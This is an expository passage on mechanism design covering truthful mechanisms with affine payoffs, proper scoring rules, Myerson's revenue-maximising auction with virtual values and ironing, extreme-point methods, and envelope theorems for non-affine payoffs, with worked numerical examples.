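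Frongillo and Kash's main theorem covers any situation in which a person of type t who reports s gets a payoff A(s, t) that is affine in t. The type may be a number, a vector, a function or a probability distribution. Truth-telling is optimal if and only if there is a convex function G such that, for every s, A(s, t) as a function of t is tangent to G at s. The proof is the one above for lines. Myerson's result is a special case, as is Rochet's version for payoffs linear in a vector of types.

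The theorem holds even if the set of types is not convex, that is, even if it leaves out some weighted averages of its members. Each payoff is affine, so its values at two types determine its value at any weighted average of them. We can therefore extend G to these averages even if nobody has those types. Archer and Kleinberg proved a similar extension result in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces* under a technical condition on the outcomes, which Frongillo and Kash remove.

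So the claim about generality is correct as far as the theorem goes. The costs show up when one tries to use it.

One drawback of Archer and Kleinberg's list is its size. Suppose there are m objects, and a bundle is worth the sum of its members' separate values. Then m numbers describe a buyer, but the list has an entry for each of the 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty bundles, as Berger and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper. Ten objects already give 1,023 entries, though the extra ones do little harm because they are linear in the original ten. For a divisible good such as water, the list is a function from quantities to values, and a finite number of coordinates may not be enough to describe it.

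Nonlinear values cause a more serious problem, as the objects worth t and t² show. Their lists (t, t²) form a curve in the plane, and this curve does not contain the averages of its points. The average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), but a buyer with t = 0.5 has the list (0.5, 0.25). Convexity of G therefore restricts how U depends on t very little. For example, the concave function t − t²/2 equals G(a, b) = a − b/2 along the curve, and this G is convex because it is affine. The function is excluded because the slope of −1/2 in the second direction would mean giving the buyer a negative amount of the second object. More generally, any function of t with a bounded second derivative is the restriction of some convex G to this curve. Unlike in Myerson's setting, the restrictions on U come from which slopes the available allocations can supply, not from its shape alone.

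Results that assume a convex set of types may also fail when the set is not convex. *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* (Carroll, 2011) gives one such result, that if nobody gains from a small lie, nobody gains from a large one. Archer and Kleinberg warn that a similar result of theirs does not extend to non-convex sets.

Suppose a seller has a painting and a vase, and a buyer's type is a point in a square that gives the buyer's value for each. Only points on three sides of the square are possible types. Along the first side, the vase is worth 0 and the painting's value rises from 0 to 1. Along the second, the painting stays at 1 and the vase's value rises from 0 to 1. Along the third, the vase stays at 1 and the painting's value falls back to 0. The seller never sells the vase. Types on the first half of the first side get nothing, and all types further along the path get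 the painting for 0.5. A buyer on the third side who values the painting at 0.2 therefore loses 0.3. No small lie helps this buyer, because reports close to the truth lead to the same sale, but claiming that the vase is worthless would avoid the loss. If every point of the square were a possible type and the seller still used only these two options, the outcome would change somewhere on the straight line between the honest report and the false one, and a type close to that point would gain from a small lie.

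Checking small lies can still be sufficient when the set of lists is not convex. Kartik and Kleiner (2024), in *Convex Choice*, give an example with three possible outcomes, 0, 1/2 and 1. A person whose ideal point is t, between 0 and 1, gets minus the distance from t to the outcome. The list for t = 0 is (0, −1/2, −1) and the list for t = 1 is (−1, −1/2, 0). Their average is (−1/2, −1/2, −1/2), which would mean indifference among the three outcomes, and no ideal point gives that, so the set is not convex. Rescaling each person's list without changing their preferences over lotteries cannot make it convex either. A theorem about convex sets of lists therefore does not apply, but working with the original one-number type shows that checking small lies is sufficient here.

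Kartik and Kleiner also object to treating types only as descriptions of preferences. A type may stand for ability, ideology or information, and an outside observer may care about it for that reason. Kartik and Kleiner therefore keep the types fixed and ask which payoffs let us check truth-telling between any two types by looking only at small lies along the segment joining them. Apart from complications with indifference, this works exactly when the types who choose any given option always form a convex set. Payoffs of the form t·x − p have this property. In the three-step rule, for example, each line is highest on a single interval.

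When types have several dimensions and lotteries are available, the condition becomes very demanding. Suppose a person with type (t₁, t₂) values a bundle (a, b) at (a·t₁ + b·t₂)². They can choose a lottery that gives one unit of either good with equal chances, or half a unit of each for certain. Types (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) both value the lottery at 1.25 and the certain bundle at 1, so they choose the lottery. Type (1, 1), halfway between them, is indifferent. Without the square, all three would be indifferent. Kartik and Kleiner prove that, under some regularity conditions, preferences satisfy the condition only if they depend on a single weighted sum of the type's components or can be represented by payoffs that are affine in the type. Their theorem gives a reason other than convenience for assuming affine payoffs, though it applies only where lotteries matter.

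### Forecasts

In forecasting, the payoff is affine without any relabelling. A forecaster believes that it will rain with probability t and reports a probability s. The payment, or *score*, is S(s, rain) if it rains and S(s, dry) if it does not. The forecaster therefore expects

t·S(s, rain) + (1 − t)·S(s, dry),

which is a straight line in t because an expected value is linear in the probabilities. A *scoring rule* specifies these payments, and it is *proper* if an honest report always gives the highest expected score.

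By the same theorem, a scoring rule is proper exactly when its lines are tangents to a convex function G. To construct one, choose G, draw the tangent at s, and read off its heights at t = 1 and t = 0. If k is the slope of the tangent, the payments are

S(s, rain) = G(s) + (1 − s)·k and S(s, dry) = G(s) − s·k.

The quadratic score comes from G(t) = t² + (1 − t)², whose slope is 4t − 2. A report of 0.7 scores 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it therefore expects 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. A report of 0.9 scores 0.98 if it rains and −0.62 if it does not, so the same forecaster would expect only 0.50 from it. The difference of 0.08 is the gap at 0.7 between the graph of G and its tangent at 0.9. For this score, the gap is always twice the square of the distance between belief and report.

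A scheme that pays the probability placed on what happened, s for rain and 1 − s for dry weather, is not proper. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 expects 0.58 from reporting that, but 0.7 from reporting that rain is certain. At a belief of 0.7, the line for the honest report therefore lies below the highest line.

Gneiting and Raftery characterised proper scores in this way in 2007 for convex sets of beliefs, and Frongillo and Kash extend the result to arbitrary sets. For example, if forecasters only hold beliefs in whole percentages, any score that is proper for those beliefs still comes from a convex function on the whole interval. The restriction therefore allows no new scoring rules, even though there are fewer lies to deter. The theorem also allows infinite penalties, which the popular logarithmic score requires. That score is the logarithm of the probability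 placed on what happened, so a forecaster who rules out rain scores minus infinity if it rains.

The theorem also applies when the forecast affects what happens. Suppose an expert predicts the outcomes of several possible decisions, and a manager then chooses one at random, with probabilities that depend on the predictions. The manager can check only the outcome of the chosen decision. The expert's type is now a table of probabilities, with one row for each decision, and the expected score is linear in its entries. Frongillo and Kash use the theorem to recover Chen and Kash's earlier result that the outcome-dependent part of the score must be divided by the probability of the chosen decision. The outcome therefore affects the score more when the decision was unlikely to be chosen.

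Tangents also show that some questions have no proper score. If a forecaster reports only a summary of their belief, the beliefs for which a given answer is best must form a convex set, just as the types who choose a given menu item do. The beliefs that share a variance need not form a convex set. Someone certain that a coin will land heads and someone certain that it will land tails both assign a variance of zero to the number of heads, but averaging their beliefs equally gives heads a probability of 1/2, with a variance of 1/4. So if forecasters report only the variance, no scoring rule can make the honest report the unique best answer for every belief.

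A forecaster holds a probability and receives a list of payoffs, one for each outcome, while a buyer in a mechanism with lotteries holds a list of payoffs and receives a probability. Frongillo and Kash use this symmetry to convert scoring rules into mechanisms and back. For example, subtracting 1/2 from the parabola behind the quadratic score gives a price list in which a chance x of getting a painting costs x² + (1 − x)² − 1/2. A buyer with a value t between 0 and 2 does best with x = 1/2 + t/4. A buyer with a value of 1.6 chooses a chance of 0.9 and pays 0.32, because the slope of the parabola at 0.9 is 1.6.

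The logarithmic score turns into a mechanism that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the buyer's value for it. The buyer pays the expected value of this lottery minus the logarithm of the sum of those exponentials. (The formula printed in Frongillo and Kash has the opposite sign, which contradicts their general construction.) The payment is never positive, so the seller pays the buyer to accept the lottery, and pays most when all outcomes are equally likely.

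## From the characterisation to the revenue-maximising auction

Because payments follow from the allocation rule, a seller who knows how likely each value is can write expected revenue in terms of the bidders' chances of winning, without mentioning prices. The seller then only has to choose an allocation rule.

### Revenue without prices

Let F(t) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most t, and let f(t) be the corresponding density. The bidder's average payment before anyone knows the value is ∫ₐᵇ P(t)·f(t) dt. Substituting the payment formula gives

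∫ₐᵇ t·Q(t)·f(t) dt − ∫ₐᵇ (∫ₐᵗ Q(z) dz)·f(t) dt − U(a).

The double integral adds up Q(z)·f(t) over all pairs in which z is below t. We can add up over t first. For a fixed z, the types above z have total probability 1 − F(z), so the double integral equals ∫ₐᵇ Q(z)·(1 − F(z)) dz. Renaming z as t and collecting terms, we get

average payment = ∫ₐᵇ [t − (1 − F(t))/f(t)]·Q(t)·f(t) dt − U(a).

The expression in square brackets is the *virtual value* of type t, written w(t) below. It is the bidder's value minus the information rent that serving this bidder creates. To see where the rent comes from, suppose the seller raises the chance of winning by ε for types in a thin band of width δ just above t. The band contains a share f(t)·δ of all types, each of which gets ε·t more value. But by the envelope formula, the payoff of every type above the band rises by ε·δ, and these types make up a share 1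 − F(t). The seller keeps the difference, which is ε·w(t) for each type in the band.

If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the virtual value is w(t) = 2t − 1. A bidder with a value of 0.4 has a virtual value of −0.2, so selling to this type costs the seller more in rents to higher types than the sale brings in.

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, identify the virtual value with marginal revenue in elementary price theory. A shop that charges t sells to a fraction q = 1 − F(t) of its customers and earns t·q per customer on average. If it lowers the price to sell slightly more, this average revenue changes with q at the rate t − (1 − F(t))/f(t), which is the virtual value. In an auction, the probability that a bidder's value exceeds t corresponds to the quantity sold.

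A type's expected payment generally differs from its virtual value times its chance of winning. In the two-bidder auction where the winner pays half their report, type 0.6 pays 0.18 on average, while its virtual value times its chance of winning is 0.12. Averaged over all types, both quantities equal 1/6.

### Revenue equivalence

The seller's expected revenue, summed over bidders, is the expected virtual value of the winner, counted as zero if nobody wins, minus the payoffs that the bidders would get at their lowest possible values. The payment rule affects expected revenue only through those payoffs. Two auctions therefore earn the same revenue on average if they always give the object to the same bidder and give each bidder the same payoff at their lowest value. Myerson states this *revenue equivalence* theorem as a corollary.

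For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first-price and second-price auctions both give the object to the bidder with the higher value. That value averages 2/3, so the winner's virtual value, and therefore revenue, averages 1/3. The same holds for an *all-pay auction*, in which both bidders pay their bids and the higher bid wins. A bidder with value t bids t²/2 in equilibrium, which is also what that bidder pays on average in the other two auctions.

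Because the theorem relies on the payment formula, it requires types to be independent and fill an interval, and bidders to be risk neutral. When values are correlated, a seller can sometimes use side bets to take the bidders' entire gain.

The theorem holds even when bidders differ, but the usual comparison of first-price and second-price auctions applies only when they are alike. When one bidder tends to have higher values than another, a bidder with the lower value sometimes wins the first-price auction. Bulow and Roberts point out that either format may then earn more, depending on whether such winners have higher or lower virtual values on average than the bidders they beat.

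### The regular case

The seller wants U(a) to be as low as participation allows, which is zero. What remains is the average, over all combinations of reports, of the sum of w(t)·x for the individual bidders. Suppose we ignore monotonicity for a moment. The seller can then maximise this sum separately for each combination of reports, by giving the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeping it if all virtual values are negative. (A seller who values the object at v keeps it if all virtual values are below v.)

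Myerson calls the problem *regular* if every bidder's virtual value is strictly increasing in the bidder's value. In that case, raising a report never turns a win into a loss, so the rule satisfies the monotonicity condition that we ignored. This holds for every combination of rival reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy if the winner pays the lowest report that would have won. The seller could not earn more by requiring only that honesty be optimal on average over the rivals' values.

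When bidders are alike, the highest virtual value belongs to the highest value. The best auction is then a second-price auction with a *reserve price*, a minimum bid set where the virtual value is zero. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2. With two bidders:

- Both values exceed 1/2 with probability 1/4. The lower one then averages 2/3, which contributes 1/6 to revenue.
- Exactly one value exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/2. The winner pays 1/2, which contributes 1/4.

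Revenue is therefore 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. (The table in kcb's notes gives 0.29 for this auction, less than the seller would earn with no reserve, and its entries for more bidders are also too low.) The gain of 1/12 comes from not selling when both values are below 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. Without a reserve, the winner's virtual value in those cases averages −1/3.

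The reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, since it is the price the seller would charge a single bidder. With n such bidders it adds 1/((n + 1)·2ⁿ) to revenue, which shrinks quickly as n grows and is less than 0.0001 for ten bidders. Adding a third bidder to an auction without a reserve raises revenue from 1/3 to 1/2, a larger gain than setting the reserve with two bidders.

A reserve price sometimes leaves the object with a seller who has no use for it. The seller must be able to commit to keeping it, because bidders who expect a second, cheaper offer will not report honestly in the first round. If values are spread evenly between 2 and 3, the virtual value is 2t − 3, which is at least 1, so the seller does best by always selling. According to kcb, the regular case always involves some risk of not selling, but its calculation is correct only if the lowest possible value is zero.

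When bidders' values have different distributions, the revenue-maximising auction may give the object to someone who does not value it most. Bulow and Roberts consider a bidder A with a value spread evenly between 0 and 10 and a bidder B with a value spread evenly between 10 and 30. An open ascending auction earns 5 on average, because B always wins at the price where A drops out. A minimum bid of 15 raises this to 11.25. The virtual values are 2t − 10 for A and 2t − 30 for B, so the best auction has reserves of 5 for A and 15 for B, and lets B win only if B's value exceeds A's by at least 10. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, A wins and pays 7. This auction earns about 12.08 on average. The seller loses some sales to B because of B's reserve and the required margin, but B pays more when B's value is high.

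### Ironing

Virtual values need not increase. Suppose the density is 3/4 for values between 0 and 1 and 1/8 for values between 1 and 3, so that three quarters of buyers have a value below 1 and the rest are spread thinly above it. (Myerson assumes a continuous density, but the jump at 1 makes no difference to the argument and keeps the arithmetic simple.) The virtual value is

2t − 4/3 for t below 1, and 2t − 3 for t above 1.

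The virtual value rises to 2/3, drops to −1 as t passes 1, and then rises again to 3. It drops because types are scarcer above 1. Raising the allocation in a thin band just above 1 reaches only a sixth as many types as in an equally thin band just below 1, while almost as many higher types collect the rent.

With a single buyer, maximising the revenue formula type by type would mean selling to types between 2/3 and 1, refusing types between 1 and 3/2, and selling again above 3/2. The formula gives about 0.365 for this rule, but no payments can make it truthful, since a buyer with a value of 1.2 would claim 0.9. The value function would rise, stay flat from 1 to 3/2 and then rise again, so it would not be convex. The seller can restore monotonicity by also serving the types between 1 and 3/2, whose negative virtual values reduce revenue by 1/32. This amounts to a posted price of 2/3, which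 the buyer accepts with probability 1/2, for revenue of 1/3. The best price above 1 is 3/2, which earns only 9/32.

With several bidders, the seller must also decide which types have priority over others. Types just below 1 have higher virtual values than types just above 1, but monotonicity requires that a higher type win at least as often as a lower one. Myerson's solution is *ironing*, which treats all types in an interval the same where pointwise maximisation would break monotonicity. If every type between c and d has the same chance of winning, only their average virtual value matters to the seller. The seller chooses c and d so that the virtual value at each equals this average. If the virtual value at c were higher than the average, for example, the seller would want to give types just below c priority over the pool, which would violate monotonicity. In the example, c is about 0.76,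 d about 1.59 and the average about 0.18.

In the best auction for two such bidders, types below 2/3 never win. If both bidders are in the pool, a coin toss decides the winner, who pays 0.76. If one is in the pool and the other is above it, the higher bidder wins and pays 1.18, halfway between the ends of the pool. Every type in the pool wins with probability 0.70, so U is a straight line with slope 0.70 from 0.76 to 1.59. The seller would prefer the slope to fall as the type passes 1, but U must be convex, so the closest the seller can get is a constant slope.

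The coin toss raises revenue to 0.598, from 0.590 in a second-price auction with the best reserve, 2/3. An example from Bulow and Roberts shows why lotteries can help a seller with limited supply. A monopolist has 20 units and could sell them all at the market-clearing price of 60, for revenue of 1,200. The monopolist can instead charge 65 for a guaranteed unit, which the 15 keenest customers accept, and raffle the other five units among the next 15 customers, with each winner paying 55. This raises revenue to 1,250. Bulow and Roberts add that the lottery in an auction need not be fair, because all types in the pool have the same ironed virtual value. The seller could, for example, favour the bidder whose name comes first alphabetically.

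Ironing is older than the theory of auctions. Bulow and Roberts trace it to Mussa and Rosen's 1978 work on product quality, and they find a numerical example in a 1931 paper by Hotelling.

### Why ironing is optimal

To see that no other monotone rule does better, let R(q) be the revenue from one buyer at the price that a fraction q of types would accept. The slope of R at q is the virtual value of the type who is just willing to buy at that price. In the example, R has local maxima of 9/32 at q = 3/16 and 1/3 at q = 1/2, with a local minimum between them at q = 1/4.

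Any monotone allocation rule for one bidder is equivalent to a random posted price. For example, if the chance of winning rises by 0.1 at a value of 0.8, the price is 0.8 with probability 0.1. The bidder's average payment is therefore a weighted average of values of R. The smallest concave function that is at least R everywhere replaces the dip with a straight line touching both humps, from q = 0.18 to q = 0.43 in the example. Since this function is never lower than R, the average payment calculated from it is at least as high.

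The slope of the new function is the *ironed virtual value*. It never falls as the type rises, so the rule that gives the object to the bidder with the highest positive ironed virtual value is monotone, and this rule maximises the bound. It gives every type in the pool the same chance of winning, so the random price is never strictly between the ends of the pool. The two functions agree at the prices that occur, so actual revenue equals the bound.

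This proof shows only that the ironed and the original virtual values give the same revenue for the ironed rule. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) presents a version of it and concludes that requiring monotonicity does not reduce optimal revenue. In the single-buyer example, however, the requirement reduces the maximum from about 0.365 to 1/3.

The straight line in R also affects the best price for a seller facing a single buyer. As the seller's own value for the object rises past about 0.18, the best price jumps from about 0.76 to about 1.59, and a price between the two is never optimal. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) constructs a distribution with infinitely many such gaps.

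### Extreme points

Another way to find the best mechanism starts from the shape of the set of value functions. As we have seen, that set is convex when payoffs are affine in the type. Expected revenue is linear in the value function. For one buyer with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, integrating by parts gives

revenue = U(1) − 2·∫₀¹ U(t) dt.

An *extreme point* of a convex set is a member that is not an average of two other members. If a value function is the average of two others, its revenue is the average of theirs, so a seller can replace any mechanism that is not extreme with another that earns at least as much. When the set is also compact, meaning roughly that it is bounded and includes its own limits, some extreme point earns at least as much as any other member.

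For a single buyer whose lowest type gets nothing, the extreme points are the value functions of posted prices and of never selling. The three-step rule from earlier sections, which sells a 50% chance of the object for 0.1 and the object for certain for 0.4, has the same value function as a price that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. If values are uniformly distributed, those prices earn 0.16 and 0.24, and the three-step rule earns their average, 0.2, so the seller would do better to charge 0.6 every time. The same argument works for any distribution, so a seller facing one buyer never needs a lottery, even when virtual values are not monotone.

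With several bidders, the seller cannot choose each bidder's chances of winning freely, because bidders compete for the same object. If n bidders are alike and the auction treats them alike, a rule that never favours lower types is feasible exactly when, for every t, types above t do not win more often than such types are present:

n·∫ₜᵇ Q(z)·f(z) dz ≤ 1 − F(t)ⁿ.

Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, determined the extreme points of sets like this one. Each extreme rule excludes all types below some cutoff. Above the cutoff, a type either wins exactly when it has the highest value, or belongs to an interval whose types all have the same chance of winning, which is their average chance of having the highest value. The pool in the two-bidder example is such an interval, and 0.70 is this average. From this theorem, we know what the best auction can look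 like before we calculate any virtual values, which then determine where the cutoff and the pools lie.

A survey with the same title by Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026) gives a shorter proof based on convex functions. Types are ranked by the share of types below them, and their chances of winning are added up from the bottom. The running total is convex because Q never falls. If no types are excluded, feasibility means that this total lies nowhere below the running total for an auction that the highest value always wins. Suppose it lies strictly above that total on some interval and is not straight there. Then it is the average of two other feasible running totals, one slightly more curved and one slightly less. So an extreme rule must have a straight running total on such an interval, which means that the chance of winning is constant there.

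### Buyers with other options

Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, apply the same idea to buyers who have alternatives to the seller's offer. A buyer of type t then participates only if U(t) is at least u₀(t), the payoff from the best alternative. If the alternatives form a menu, u₀ is also a maximum of affine functions, and the feasible value functions are the convex functions with slopes between 0 and 1 that lie between u₀ and an upper limit. Augias and Uhe call such a set a *convex function interval*. Their main theorem is that, at every type, an extreme point of this set either touches u₀ or the upper limit or is straight, with conditions on how the straight pieces join.

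In the selling problem, an extreme mechanism leaves some types with their preferred alternative and sells the object with certainty to types above a cutoff. It may also pool intervals of types in between, giving every type in an interval the average of the chances that the alternatives would have given those types.

Augias and Uhe show that in the regular case the seller does not need pools, and the cutoff is still the type with a virtual value of zero. Suppose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a regulator requires the seller to sell a 50% chance of getting the object for 0.1. Without the requirement, the seller would charge 0.5 for the object. With it, the best price for the whole object is 0.35, because a buyer with a value of 0.5 then gets a payoff of 0.15 from either option. The same types buy the whole object in both cases.

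This rule can fail if virtual values are not monotone. In an example by Augias and Uhe, values cluster around 0.13 for about 70% of buyers and around 0.75 for the rest, and the menu of alternatives is rich. The best mechanism pools an interval of intermediate types, while types just below and just above it keep their alternatives. Without those alternatives, a single posted price would be optimal for the same distribution. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) already applies the extreme-point theorem to a different allocation problem.

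### Revenue that is not linear

Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, study auctions in which revenue is not linear in the chances of winning. In one of their examples, bidders can invest before the auction. Spending a² makes the object worth 2·√t·a to a bidder of type t. A bidder who expects to win with probability x does best by choosing a = √t·x, which gives an expected payoff of t·x² before any payment to the seller. For a fixed x, this payoff is still affine in t, so Myerson's argument applies with x² as the slope of the value function. Average revenue from a bidder is the average of w(t)·x². But the seller can no longer maximise separately for each combination of reports, because the benefit of letting a bidder win in one case depends on how often that bidder wins in others.

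Andreyanov and colleagues choose two distributions for which the virtual value is F(t) for the first bidder and F(t)² for the second. Giving the object to the bidder with the higher virtual value earns the seller 10/21, or about 0.476. Always selling to the first bidder earns 1/2, and their general solution implies that no auction earns more. When the object goes to the bidder with the higher virtual value, both bidders invest although only one can win, and the seller bears part of the wasted cost through lower payments.

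Extreme points remain useful here because revenue is convex in the chances of winning. The revenue from an average of two rules is at most the average of their revenues, so one of the two rules is again at least as good as the average rule. Andreyanov and colleagues prove that, even when bidders differ, the extreme points are exactly the outcomes of *score allocations*. These rules give each bidder a score that strictly increases with their report, and the bidder with the highest score wins unless all scores are negative. Breaking ties in a pool alphabetically is a score allocation, since the scores can rank every pooled type of one bidder above every pooled type of the other. A fair coin toss is an average of two such rules, so it is not extreme once the seller may treat bidders differently.

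For these extreme cases, Andreyanov and colleagues replace Myerson's virtual values with scores that also account for how raising one bidder's chance of winning reduces the others' chances. These scores coincide with virtual values when revenue is linear in the chances of winning. If bidders are risk averse, revenue can instead be concave in those chances, and the best auction may not be an extreme point. The seller may then prefer to give a low type the object with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, even when no other bidder has priority.

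## Payoffs that are not affine in the type

Myerson's bidder values a chance x of winning at t·x. Suppose instead that an allocation x is worth v(x, t) to type t, where v need not be affine in t. The type is still a single number, and the payoff is v(x, t) − p. The integral formula needs little change, but the other half of Myerson's lemma no longer holds. Some types may gain by lying even if the allocation rises with the report and the payments follow the formula.

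The slope of v(x, t) in t at a fixed allocation x, written g(x, t), is the direct effect of the type on the payoff. When v(x, t) = t·x, this slope is x.

### The envelope theorem for arbitrary menus

The textbook derivation of the formula considers a truthful person whose type rises slightly. Their payoff changes because the type has changed and because the report has changed with it. If the report was optimal, the change in report has no first-order effect on the payoff, so only the direct effect of the type remains. This reasoning assumes that the payoff varies smoothly with the report. Sinander (2022), in *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, points out that Myerson's revenue-maximising auction violates that assumption because its allocation rule jumps.

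Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, removed the assumption. Their theorem puts no conditions on the set of options, which could be a list of houses in no particular order. It requires only that the value of each option be a smooth enough function of the type (differentiable, and equal to the integral of its slope) and that some function ℓ(t) with a finite integral satisfy |g(x, t)| ≤ ℓ(t) for every option x. Every truthful mechanism then satisfies

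U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ g(x(z), z) dz.

The proof has two steps. First, fix a type s and look at how much better each type t does than it would with s's allocation and payment:

U(t) − [v(x(s), t) − p(s)].

This gap is never negative, and it is zero at t = s, so it has a minimum there. If U is differentiable at s, the slope of the gap at s must be zero, so U′(s) = g(x(s), s). The options need no structure because only the type varies in this argument.

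Second, U must equal the integral of its slope. When the type moves from s to t, no option's value changes by more than the area under ℓ between s and t, so U, the value of the best option, cannot change by more than that either. This rules out jumps in U and functions like the Cantor function.

To see why the bound matters, suppose a menu contains a free option for every x in (0, 1], worth 2tx/(t² + x²) to type t. Type 0 gets 0 from every option, and every other type t chooses x = t and gets 1. The direct effect g is zero at those choices, so the formula would make U constant, but U jumps from 0 to 1. At t = 0, option x has slope 2/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks, and any function ℓ that bounded every option's slope would have infinite area under it near zero. An unbounded slope alone does not make the formula fail. The value √t has slope 1/(2√t), which is also unbounded near zero,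 but the area under it is finite.

Sinander proves the theorem under a condition slightly weaker than the bound. Differentiability is harder to give up. Carbajal and Ely's *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence* (2012) shows that with kinked payoffs, the allocation rule may determine only a range of possible payoffs.

### A rule that satisfies the formula and fails

A language school gives every student a free textbook. Students can take only the textbook (option A) or add a place in an intermediate class (option B). A student's type t is the share of the language they already know, and the class is worth 4t(1 − t) to them. It is worth nothing to a complete beginner, who cannot follow it, or to a fluent speaker, who has nothing to learn, and 1 to a student who knows half the language. We leave out the textbook's value because everyone gets it.

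Suppose the school puts students who report more than 1/2 in the class and charges them 1. This rule is monotone if we count B as the larger allocation. It also satisfies the envelope formula, because the direct effect of the type is zero up to 1/2 and 4 − 8t above it, and integrating from 1/2 to t gives 4t(1 − t) − 1, which is an honest student's payoff from taking the class and paying for it. But this payoff is negative for every t above 1/2, and it falls to −1 for a fluent speaker, who gains nothing from the class. All students above 1/2 would therefore rather understate their knowledge and keep only the textbook.

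Now suppose the school charges 0.75 and admits only students who report between 1/4 and 3/4. As the report rises, the allocation goes from A to B and back to A, so the rule is not monotone whichever option we count as larger. Truthful reporting is still optimal, because the class is worth exactly 0.75 to students at 1/4 and 3/4, more to those in between, and less to everyone else.

### Integral monotonicity

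A condition that separates the two rules comes from comparing honesty with a lie directly. If type t reports s, the payoff differs from U(s) only because t values the allocation x(s) differently:

v(x(s), t) − p(s) = U(s) + ∫ₛᵗ g(x(s), z) dz.

With affine payoffs, the integral was just (t − s)·x(s). Here it depends on the whole curve between s and t. By the envelope formula, the honest payoff is U(s) + ∫ₛᵗ g(x(z), z) dz. Honesty is therefore at least as good as the lie exactly when

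∫ₛᵗ [g(x(z), z) − g(x(s), z)] dz ≥ 0.

(If t is below s, the integral is minus the one from t to s.) An allocation rule satisfies *integral monotonicity* if this inequality holds for every pair of types. Under the conditions of the envelope theorem, a rule is implementable if and only if it has this property, and the payments are

p(t) = v(x(t), t) − ∫ₐᵗ g(x(z), z) dz − U(a).

Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, prove the equivalence in a few lines and credit earlier versions to Rochet and to Carbajal and Ely, among others.

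The school's first rule fails the condition when s = 1/2 and t is any higher type, because the bracket, 4 − 8z, is negative between s and t. In the second rule, with s = 0, the bracket is zero up to 1/4, positive from 1/4 to 1/2, negative from 1/2 to 3/4, and zero afterwards. The running total therefore rises to 0.25 and then falls back to zero. The condition allows the bracket to be negative for some types as long as the total from s never drops below zero.

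When v is t·x, integral monotonicity reduces to ordinary monotonicity. The inequality becomes

∫ₛᵗ [x(z) − x(s)] dz ≥ 0,

which clearly holds if x never falls. Conversely, if we write the inequality a second time with s and t exchanged and add the two, the integrals of x(z) cancel, leaving (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)) ≥ 0. So x(t) is at least x(s) whenever t is above s.

Pavan and colleagues concede that integral monotonicity is generally hard to work with. It has to hold for every pair of types, and checking each pair involves the allocations of all the types in between. Many researchers therefore look for simpler conditions that imply it.

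### Single crossing

The best known of these is single crossing. For payoffs v(x, t) − p, it means that the extra value of a larger allocation, v(x′, t) − v(x, t) with x′ > x, never falls as t rises. Equivalently, g(x, t) never falls as x rises.

Single crossing makes monotonicity and the envelope formula sufficient again. Suppose x is nondecreasing. If s is below t, every type z between them gets at least x(s), so g(x(z), z) is at least g(x(s), z) and the bracket is never negative. If s is above t, every type between them gets at most x(s), so the bracket is never positive, but the integral runs from the higher type to the lower, which reverses its sign. The inequality holds in both cases.

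If higher types are willing to pay strictly more for a larger allocation, monotonicity is also necessary. Suppose type t is above s but gets a smaller allocation. Type s chose the larger allocation, so the extra value to s at least covers the extra payment. The extra value to t is greater, so t would gain by reporting s.

The school's class violates single crossing because its value rises with a student's knowledge until the student knows half the language, and then falls. If every student knew less than half, single crossing would hold, and the truthful rules would be those that admit all students above some cutoff.

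This is the standard argument for quasilinear preferences. A working version of Sinander's *The converse envelope theorem* (2021) presents the argument to show that it fails when money enters the payoff in other ways. The argument needs only a ranking of the options for which g rises from lower options to higher ones, even if x is not a number. If some pairs are unranked, rules that give higher types higher options are still implementable, but so are some others.

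Sinander's main application is selling information. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win a race, and buyers must publish forecasts. A buyer's score is the probability they gave to the winner, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This score is proper, so buyers report what they believe. A buyer of type t values each point of score at t. With no information, the expected score is 0.577, and with full information it is 1. A tip that reveals only whether the first horse will win raises the expected score to 0.805, and so does the same kind of tip about the second horse.

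A seller could give low types the first tip and high types the second, at the same price. Nobody gains by lying, although neither tip is more informative. But a low type and a high type could share their tips and work out the winner. Sinander proves that, under a strict form of single crossing, a rule is truthful and prevents such sharing exactly when a higher type's information is at least as useful as a lower type's for every decision.

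### Changing the scale of the type

Some curved payoffs become affine when we measure the type differently, as the painting worth √t did when r = √t became the type. The same works for any payoff that can be written as

v(x, t) = A(x)·h(t) + B(x) + C(t).

Myerson's lemma then applies with h(t) as the type and A(x) as the allocation. B(x) acts as a discount on the payment. C(t) does not affect incentives to report truthfully because it does not depend on the report.

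A payoff that is nonlinear only in the allocation does not need a new type, as the auction with investment showed. In *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024), the payoff is t·φ(x) minus a payment, where φ is increasing. Truth-telling requires φ(x(t)) to be monotone, and since φ is increasing, x(t) must be monotone too.

The change of scale also explains why, in the earlier example where an allocation x was worth x·t², no truthful mechanism produced the convex function U(t) = 2(t − 1). In terms of r = t², this function is 2(√r − 1), which is concave. Whether a function is convex depends on how we measure the type, and convexity is the right test only on a scale that makes payoffs affine.

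Revenue calculations give the same answer on either scale. For general v, the argument that led to virtual values shows that the average payment is the average of

v(x(t), t) − g(x(t), t)·(1 − F(t))/f(t),

minus U(a). Suppose a painting is worth √t and t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expression for a sale is (3t − 1)/(2√t), which is positive for types above 1/3. The best price is therefore √(1/3), or about 0.577. Working with r = √t, whose distribution function is r², leads to the same price.

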